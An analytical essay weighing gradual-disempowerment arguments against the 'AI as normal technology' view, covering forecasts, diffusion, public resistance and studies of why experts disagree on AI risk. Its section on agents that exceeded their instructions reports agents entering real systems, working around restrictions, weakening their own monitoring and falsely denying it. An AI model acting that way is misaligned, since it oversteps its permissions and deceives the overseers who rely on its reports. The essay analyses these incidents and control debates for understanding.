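According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. An agent that works unaided for hours has a lot of autonomy over how it does a task but almost none over which task it does. The bank's program would be in a similar position if it investigated applications by itself but had no say in how much the bank lent to farmers.

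This refutes "AI is always people" as a general rule, because nobody secretly performs these steps. It doesn't confirm Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that AI systems will run the economy.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed cases in which agents took actions nobody had asked for. During security tests, Claude models entered real outside systems. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. In October it reported other unintended actions on real websites and said in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

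OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune. A few days later, ABC News reported two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. One of these agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Gebru and Bender argue that the summer's hacking incidents were failures of security. They are right that people left systems poorly secured, but that explains how the agents could get in, not why they kept going. When the agents met obstacles, they pursued their goal by trying other routes and taking steps that no engineer had chosen. Pursuing a goal in this way is functional agency, and these cases confirm it about as clearly as behaviour can.

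These cases don't establish intentional agency, because people set the goals by asking the agents to complete a test or a job. Training that rewards finished tasks could teach a system to get past obstacles without the system wanting anything. The false denial is also ambiguous. A person who falsely says "I didn't do it" usually remembers the act and hopes to be believed, but an agent may produce the same sentence because it lost track of what it had done, or because people in its training data usually deny such things.

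A philosopher who accepts List's looser definition of intentional agency may reasonably say that these agents had it. The incidents can't settle which definition is right, because both sides already agree about what the agents did.

The disclosures also don't show how common such behaviour is. Companies run agents an enormous number of times and report the cases they notice and consider worth reporting. Without the number of runs, a list of incidents shows that such behaviour can happen, but it is a poor guide to how much the bank should worry about its own program.

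### Earlier forecasts

People who study AI have often underestimated its progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people estimated the risks and progress of several technologies. About half were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, and the rest were experts. When the institute scored the early results in 2025, it looked at four questions about AI, three on benchmarks and one on a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI models achieved the Olympiad result in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 and experts 8.6%.

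The experts did better, though still badly. The sample is limited, because the four questions are about one technology and closely related. It does show that a low estimate of AI progress wasn't the safe, sober choice it may have seemed in 2022.

Forecasters who expect rapid progress have also overestimated it. Some had argued that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked back on those arguments that month in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster and without any very large jumps.

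Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how easy it is to overcorrect. In January she guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (20th percentile 15 hours, 80th percentile 40). In March METR, which she had since joined, estimated that a new Claude model had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, though she noted that the estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In November METR's figure was 27 hours, on harder tasks. Her January guess now looks better than it did to her in March, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

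The best-known forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which Bender and Hanna treated as science fiction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that can do nearly everything, but their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule. The scenario overstated the speed of progress, but this record doesn't support treating it as science fiction.

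The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has changed its dates repeatedly. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They said they were relying less on time horizons because nobody knows how long a time horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite length would be enough.

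In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their timelines much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. This means a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

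Their main reason was an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research and development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A 1.7-times speed-up would put the acceleration five months ahead of their original scenario, even though benchmark progress had been behind that scenario in the summer.

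Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep rivals from using it, and METR says that much of the removed material has several plausible interpretations. The forecasters' methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but at least two of them use data about Anthropic and so aren't independent checks. The forecasters also published quickly and warned of possible errors. Anyone with Lean can check a mathematical proof, but a reader of the November forecast has to trust METR's reading of documents that Anthropic chose to show it.

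None of this makes the forecast wrong, and its date is close enough that people will soon know whether it was right. A critic who thinks it absurd can write down her own forecast for the end of 2027.

### Few critics gave dates

Sociotechnical critics have published very few dated predictions about AI capability that anyone could score in the same way. In January, Bender denied that anything sold as AI "soon will be" what its promoters claim, but she gave no deadline, and scoring her denial would also require her and the promoters to agree on what they had claimed. In their September article, Gebru and Bender judged results that had already appeared. Their scepticism about mathematical novelty looks badly timed after the proofs that appeared in the following months, but they hadn't predicted that such proofs would never come.

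The comparison is lopsided because forecasters who give numbers can be embarrassed, as Kokotajlo and Cotra have been, while a critic who says "hype" every year never has to commit to a date by which she could be proved wrong. Many critics would answer that their job is to document harm to people now, and that predicting when superhuman AI will arrive already accepts the companies' framing. That is a fair reason not to make forecasts, but a weaker reason to be confident that other people's forecasts are wrong. Critics who claim that transformative AI is far off are also making a forecast, even if they give no date.

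Kapoor's criticism is more specific. He and Narayanan have long argued that success on benchmarks won't carry over quickly into messy work, and METR's results on judgement and OpenAI's internal figures fit that view so far. It would count against their view if agents soon became as good at open-ended work as they are at code.

### Meaning, responsibility and profit

Faster AI progress would not affect several of the critics' claims. No proof could show that Bender should accept the term "artificial intelligence", or that a model means anything by what it writes.

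Greater capability doesn't settle who is responsible for what an AI system does, either. Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), a Turkish version of Gebru and Bender's article, objects to talk of "rogue models" because it helps companies avoid answering for what they did. Critics object to the word "agent" for the same reason. Whether a company should pay for damage its agents cause is for courts and legislators to decide, and they already hold people liable for dogs, employees and faulty brakes on quite different grounds.

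The tests also don't measure who benefits. A correct proof is available to everyone who can read it, but one company may own the model that found it. A laboratory that can spend $23,000 a day on one researcher's agents can use them in ways that a public university can't. Critics who worry about power concentrating in a few firms have, if anything, more reason for concern when the products work.

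## Will capable AI be handed decisions quickly?

A bank can install a better loan program the day it is released, but it could take years to decide which loans the program may approve alone, retrain the loan officers and satisfy the regulator. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to shorten that delay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the equivalent delay across the whole economy to last decades, however fast the models improve.

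### From models to institutions

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, uses the word "normal" in a slightly misleading way, because it calls electricity and the internet normal too. Its claim is that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted on the blog of former IBM executive Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Diffusion here means the spread of a technology from invention through products into everyday use by people and organisations.

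In a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) divides AI's development and adoption into four stages. First, models improve. Second, companies turn them into products such as coding agents. Third, early users find out what the products are good for. Programmers, for example, began by letting agents improvise and later developed more careful methods. Fourth, whole industries reorganise around the technology. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

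His analogy is the electrification of factories. A single steam engine used to drive every machine through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners tried to swap the engine for an electric one and change nothing else, which didn't work. The gains came about 40 years later, after they rearranged their factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained, hired and fired workers.

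The comparison may overstate the delay, because a factory owner had to rebuild, while a bank can reach the newest model over the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, accept that companies can now deploy a new capability instantly, but they argue that people don't necessarily use what they have access to. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Most doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

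But the ChatGPT example also shows that some barriers to diffusion are just awkward menus, which a company can remove overnight. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, switched to thinking automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without anyone having to retrain or reorganise.

Other barriers lie in the work itself. Narayanan divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that the engineer understands well enough to answer for. Coding was perhaps a third of the work. If AI does that third ten times as fast and nothing else changes, a project still takes 70% as long as before, and even instant coding would leave two-thirds of the work. Projects would speed up more if AI also got good at deciding and delivering, but models did badly at open-ended judgement in METR's November tests, which supports Narayanan's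 view for now.

### Capability and reliability

People who deploy AI cite reliability as their main concern, and Narayanan's group at Princeton has tried to measure it separately from capability. Suppose the loan program judges 70% of applications correctly. It might get every salaried applicant right and most self-employed ones wrong. The bank could then use it for salaried applicants and leave the rest to its officers. Or it might have a 30% chance of getting any given application wrong, and then an officer would have to check them all. None of the agent benchmarks the group examined would distinguish between these two cases.

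The group combined 10 to 12 measures of reliability. These measures cover whether an agent gives the same result each time, copes with small changes in its surroundings and can tell whether it has succeeded, and whether people can recover from its failures. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

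If the failure rate of a bank's program falls from 15% to 5%, the bank has a third as many mistakes to correct. But if the bank handles 100,000 applications a year, the program would still fail on 5,000 of them.

Cotra, the forecaster who later joined METR, thinks the reliability of AI agents could improve suddenly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan that Asterisk magazine published in April 2025, she suggested that agents may lack only one or two abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from a few examples. Once those reached human level, agents might become dependable in many jobs at once. Narayanan expects slower progress because he thinks agents will have to learn much of their work inside real organisations. A company has to wait for real cases, and customers may not want agents to practise on theirs. He conceded that slow improvement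 was only the most likely outcome, not a logical necessity.

For now, he says, an agent can have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, automated, or used where the stakes are high. The bank could automate a narrow program that only assesses loans, or give its officers a general assistant and have them check its work. A general assistant that lent money by itself would have all three properties, which would be risky.

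### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, much as machines took over most physical work. Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the lifting.

They can expect both wide automation and human control because they don't think intelligence automatically brings power. Wladawsky-Berger reports that they split intelligence into capability and power, which is the ability to change one's environment. A highly capable loan program that can't access the bank's accounts has almost no power. People give AI power by handing over passwords, budgets and legal authority, and they can choose to hand over less. The bank could cap the sums the program may lend, log every decision and keep a switch that freezes payments. None of these measures requires the program to have good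 intentions. The 2025 guide claims that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

This sounds overconfident after a year in which agents got into systems nobody had given them access to. But Narayanan had told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and should build defences that would still work if one did.

He also doubts that AI working alone will leave people far behind. Someone from the ancient past would think a modern person superintelligent because of her learning and tools, even though their brains are equally good. AI is another tool, so AI alone should be compared with people who use AI. In chess, even this comparison favors AI, since a grandmaster can add little to the best programs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks resemble chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people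 at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Narayanan's view of AI-run companies is less clear. Cotra described a world in which humans are chief executives in name but must let AI make every decision because every other company does. He answered, "I think we're definitely headed for that world", but said the change would take decades and that he wasn't sure it was a safety risk. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasonably asks what is normal about that. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan called a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", even if the AI is aligned, and said governments should prevent it.

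The two statements are compatible if there is a firm distinction between a chief executive who always follows AI advice and an AI system that runs the company. Kulveit and colleagues have good reason to doubt that the distinction would last. The executive would lose business to rivals if she ignored good advice, and after a few years she might no longer know enough to question it.

### What the two camps agreed

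In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. The article grew out of a workshop where people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They defined this as AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that the result would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

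This is a large concession, because readers often take *AI as Normal Technology* to claim that institutions would slow down any AI, however capable. A system that adapts as well as the best people could presumably learn a bank's unwritten rules, as a new employee does. The joint article therefore turns part of the causal disagreement about diffusion into a forecast disagreement about whether such a system is coming.

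Readers can already check other predictions in the article. Both camps thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. One benchmark they named was Humanity's Last Exam. The best score on it was 8% in early 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proofs of autumn 2026 make that look too cautious, at least for mathematics.

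They still disagreed about how AI would get from one stage to the next. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would accelerate dramatically once AI automated AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought strong AGI would need feedback from the real world, which takes time to collect. Neither side would have been surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would probably fix such failures within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer, and that people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

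The camps also agreed that nobody should give current AI autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decisions. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* authors allowed that people might later hand over important decisions if the systems were rigorously proven safe. They doubted that any measure could control a misaligned strong AGI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were more willing to rely on control measures.

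At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for strong AGI. The AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts sharply, so the agreement about the next few years may no longer hold. The article also did not represent critics in general. Many of them dispute its claim that the spread of AI through the economy is "generally good", and in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) rejects even the label.

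### The assistant that would change Narayanan's view

Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that a fairly general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026, one that worked out of the box, sent emails, booked flights and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said this "would definitely be a big shift" and would significantly change his view of the pace of change. It would mean developers had overcome half a dozen barriers in a year or two, including cost, unreliability and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or email.

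He promised to reconsider how quickly AI would affect the world, but didn't say he would give up the rest of his framework. Five months later, he and Kapoor wrote that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views. The two statements are consistent only if the assistant counts as a finished product people can rely on and the breakthrough counts as just a better model.

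Narayanan doesn't seem to have announced a verdict. His July 2026 keynote didn't return to the assistant, although its finding about reliability suggests he thought the barriers were still there. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes one from August that uses two case studies to argue that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), Narayanan was still arguing that AI is a normal technology.

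The test is also vague. Some people would happily use an assistant that booked nine flights out of ten correctly, and others would delete it after one serious mistake. The test would have been more useful if he and Cotra had agreed on a failure rate.

Another of Cotra's questions is closer to the dispute about disempowerment. She asked what he would think if outsiders could see inside AI companies and found AI systems leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums. He called this "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views. OpenAI's account of its own research falls short of that scenario, since agents complete many of the tasks but people still decide which results to pursue.

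### When competition removes the check

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to give up human checks because rivals that do so will be faster and cheaper. This is compatible with Narayanan's point about reliability, because dropping a check gives a company an advantage only once the AI makes few enough mistakes. Suppose a program decides a bank's loans and a loan officer checks each decision. The check costs $50 and catches every mistake, and a missed mistake costs $10,000. If the program gets 1% of loans wrong, the check prevents an average loss of $100 per loan, so the bank keeps the officer. If the error rate falls to 0.3%, the check prevents a loss of only $30, which is less than it costs, and a rival that drops it can offer cheaper loans.

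A fine can delay delegation but doesn't prevent it. If a regulator added a fine of $10,000 per mistake, the officer's check would be worth $60 at an error rate of 0.3%, and she would stay until the rate fell below 0.25%. By then only one loan in 400 would be bad, and she might well have stopped looking for mistakes. A law requiring her signature would keep her in the process but couldn't make her read the files.

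The slow diffusion of AI so far may be weak evidence of what will happen later. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that a technology's effects can arrive gradually at first even if the technology is unlike earlier ones.

Narayanan's habits show how much work it takes to stay in control when using AI. He spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and new ways of working with AI. He tries to master a task himself before using AI for it, and if he isn't exhausted at the end of the day, he concludes that he has handed over too much. A professor can choose to work this way, but a loan officer with a daily quota probably can't. A bank that gave every officer ten hours a week to study would have higher costs than its competitors.

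### Jobs and prescriptions in 2026

American employers have not yet replaced enough people with AI for it to stand out in the national figures. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had slipped by 6,000. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million total layoffs and discharges in an ordinary month.

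Companies' statements about layoffs are weak evidence in either direction. Narayanan reports that in every software case he and Kapoor examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. But looking only at layoffs misses people whom companies decided not to hire because of AI. Goldman Sachs thinks AI is hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

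Narayanan also points to occupations that have lasted despite predictions that AI would end them. A decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but there are now more of them. Nearly ten years ago, AI could already translate almost as well as people, yet the number of human translators has remained fairly stable.

These examples are good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, but the number of jobs is a poor measure of influence. Some of the translators in Bender's account still had work, but they were paid less to correct machine translations. A bank could keep all its loan officers and have them only explain the program's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues would also expect healthy employment in 2026, because wages rise before they collapse in the economic model the paper borrows.

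A medical pilot in Utah shows more directly how an institution hands over a decision. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October that the state was allowing an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

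Narayanan could point out that the system chooses from a short list of topical treatments, so Utah has accepted a narrow tool in order to automate decisions that affect health. Kulveit and colleagues could note that the physician's role is scheduled to shrink after a few hundred patients, and a busy service might see that many within weeks. If the pilot goes well, the company will have an obvious reason to ask for a longer list.

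### Would people resist?

Jedlička, at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected in August 2026 that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers. He calls these scenarios technologically deterministic. The strong form of technological determinism holds that technology develops according to its own logic and dictates how society changes. A weaker form lets society influence technology in return, but still treats technical momentum as the main cause. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

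Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict in particular. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Many of the people AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", who depend on the industry for their living, facing a movement of people who have lost work or autonomy to it.

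This conflict could start before the technology is ready, because people act on what they expect, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough depositors believe it. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so he doubts that disempowerment would be uniform worldwide.

Most of this criticism doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because they also reject determinism and describe their view as partly a prescription. But rejecting determinism creates a difficulty for them. If people decide how fast to adopt a technology, the 40 years that factories took to reorganise are little guide to how long banks must take. Institutions that were frightened or greedy enough could hand over decisions much sooner.

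The best reply to Jedlička is in a paper he cites, Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Dafoe, who later co-wrote the article that gave structural risk its usual form, argued that each view can be right at a different scale. One company or town can refuse a technology, but economic and military competition favours those that adopt whatever makes them stronger. Over a long period, the outcome can therefore look inevitable even though everybody had a choice. Kulveit and colleagues rely on such competition, so they need not assume that technology has a logic of its own. Resistance would have to spread widely, or lead to an agreement between rivals, to change the result.

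Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Timing also matters, since a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold off a revolution. They have therefore considered revolt, but their argument depends heavily on this assumption. The government would need the apparatus before the revolt began, and people who saw the apparatus coming would have a reason to revolt earlier.

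American voters gave some support to Jedlička's view on 3 November 2026. Political Wire, citing CNBC's count, reported 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, and voters opposed the data centres in nearly all of them. According to Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Education Week reported in September that New York City had banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students.

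People who voted against data centres were taking an active part in decisions about AI infrastructure. But they complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, so their votes are weak evidence of their views on AI that makes decisions. A company that loses one vote can also build somewhere else. In December, Goldman Sachs estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were still 319,000 above trend.

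The school bans are better evidence for Jedlička, because they restrict the use of AI itself. They also suggest that resistance is most likely to last where institutions face little competition. A public school district loses few pupils if the next district uses more AI, but a bank that refused to automate could lose its customers within a year or two.

### People who hand over their own decisions

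People resist only if they dislike what is happening to them, and *Who's in Charge?* suggests that some of them like it. Two of its four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other two, including lead author Mrinank Sharma, were working for Anthropic at the time, which makes the chatbot in the study.

Sharma and his colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: Claude distorting the user's picture of reality, the user delegating moral judgements to Claude, and the user delegating actions that ought to reflect their own values. In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before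 replying.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases among them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use.

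More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, so a person might have rated some of the "severe" cases moderate. The ratings also measure only the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since users who regret sending a message may not come back to tell Claude.

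In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks received more approval than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kind of person who leaves feedback may have changed.

The approval ratings are a problem for Jedlička's view that some people will react against AI, because people rarely rebel against something they enjoy, though he also expects others to grow attached to it. The low rate of severe cases fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, since it suggests that most users still make their own decisions even though asking AI for advice has become common. In a Gallup study that 404 Media reported in November 2026, 68% of young people across 16 countries had asked AI for advice.

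None of these numbers measures how fast institutions are delegating. A loan officer who approves the program's recommendations without reading them would not appear in a consumer chatbot's records. The study's definition of disempowerment also excludes some of what worries Kulveit and colleagues, because it doesn't count deference as a loss if a person's beliefs stay accurate and her actions fit her values. By that standard, an officer who understood and agreed with every recommendation would be fully empowered, even if the bank could dismiss her and still make the same loans.

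## How much of the disagreement do studies trace to forecasts?

Researchers have studied why people disagree about the risks of AI by having opponents argue for two months, analyzing podcast interviews, and surveying AI experts. None of these researchers set out to study sociotechnical critics, and most of the people they studied were arguing about extinction or lost jobs rather than gradual disempowerment. Still, their results come closest to measuring how much of the disagreement a shared forecast would settle.

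### An eight-week argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024; journal version in *Risk Analysis*, 2025), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 people with very different estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

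The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters badly underestimated progress in AI. All the sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%.

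The participants read background material, wrote forecasts and debated one another online and in moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk, not to anything the sceptics had said.

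Each group could summarise most of the other's best arguments by the end, so ignorance of the other side is unlikely to explain much of the gap. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's argument that survival also requires many things to go right.

Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated.

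### Scoring a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. Rosenberg's team and the participants came up with about 250 candidates, nearly all of which would have known answers by 2030. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 candidates and about an hour on each of four others.

The first score measures how much one person would learn from the answer to a question. Suppose a participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives the crux a 35% chance of coming true, and if it does, she would raise her forecast to 28%. If it doesn't, her forecast would have to fall to about 15.7%, because the two forecasts, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average 20%. A question scores well if she is unsure of the answer and either answer would change her forecast a lot. An event she considers almost impossible scores badly, even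 if it would alarm her.

The second score measures whether an answer would bring two people closer together. The best question on this measure asked whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things outside the laboratory: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael:

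| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the evaluator says yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To work out the expected gap in 2030, the researchers combine the two forecasts about the evaluator into one probability, 22.2%. A simple weighted average then gives

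0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The researchers score disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives a reduction of 5.35%, to a gap of 21.48 points. Their headline finding that one of the best near-term questions would close only about 5% of the gap comes from this calculation.

The 5% is the expected effect of learning one answer, not the share of the disagreement that forecasts account for. In one sense forecasts account for all of it, because the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is itself a forecast. If the evaluator says yes, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly will. They will move closer only if the answer is no.

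The method also makes large reductions in disagreement hard to find. Yael can't expect her own forecast to fall, because she should then have lowered it already. The expected gap shrinks only because the combined probability is lower than hers. If she and Blake had given the question the same probability, the score could not have shown any expected convergence. The sceptics were limited too, because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it above 1%. Because the participants made these forecasts for only one crux at a time, the study can't show how far several surprises together would move them.

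Several popular topics mattered very little. Neither group's median participant expected to change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4% a year, or if AI wrote leading apps and academic articles by itself. The median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%, but neither group expected the answer to change its view of the risk by much. The proofs of autumn 2026 seem to be the kind of event this question described. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, those proofs should have done little to settle their argument. But people can be wrong about what would change their minds, and 722 manuscripts in one day may be a bigger shock than anyone imagined in 2023.

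For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate in that case, but would raise it to 1% if superforecasters became much more worried. Part of the dispute is therefore about whom to trust, and better forecasts of AI capability wouldn't necessarily resolve that.

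### The same AI, four centuries apart

The two groups almost agreed on one long-range forecast. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 somebody would develop AI that beats people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But they differed widely on when AI would overtake people as the main influence on the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

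This was the closest the study came to gradual disempowerment. The two groups seemed to disagree about what would follow from the technology, and they only partly agreed about the technology itself. People who agree that something will happen by 2100 may still expect it 60 years apart. The sceptics also had doubts about capability. They thought that the last few per cent of tasks might need humans for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that AI might run out of useful training data.

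Other reasons were closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Sceptics thought that powerful AI might cost too much to use widely, or that societies might decide against using it. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. The 405-year gap therefore combines a disagreement about forecasts with one about causes, and it isn't possible to tell from the answers how much of the gap is due to each.

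The groups were also closer on a wider set of bad outcomes, which included the population halving and well-being falling severely. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of these happening in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They differed mainly on timing. The concerned group gave a 35% chance for the period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 7.6%. The thousand-year figures should be treated with caution, since most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years.

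Even if participants had agreed on a forecast for economic growth, they would have disagreed about how that growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took explosive growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Both the concerned group and the sceptics included people on each side.

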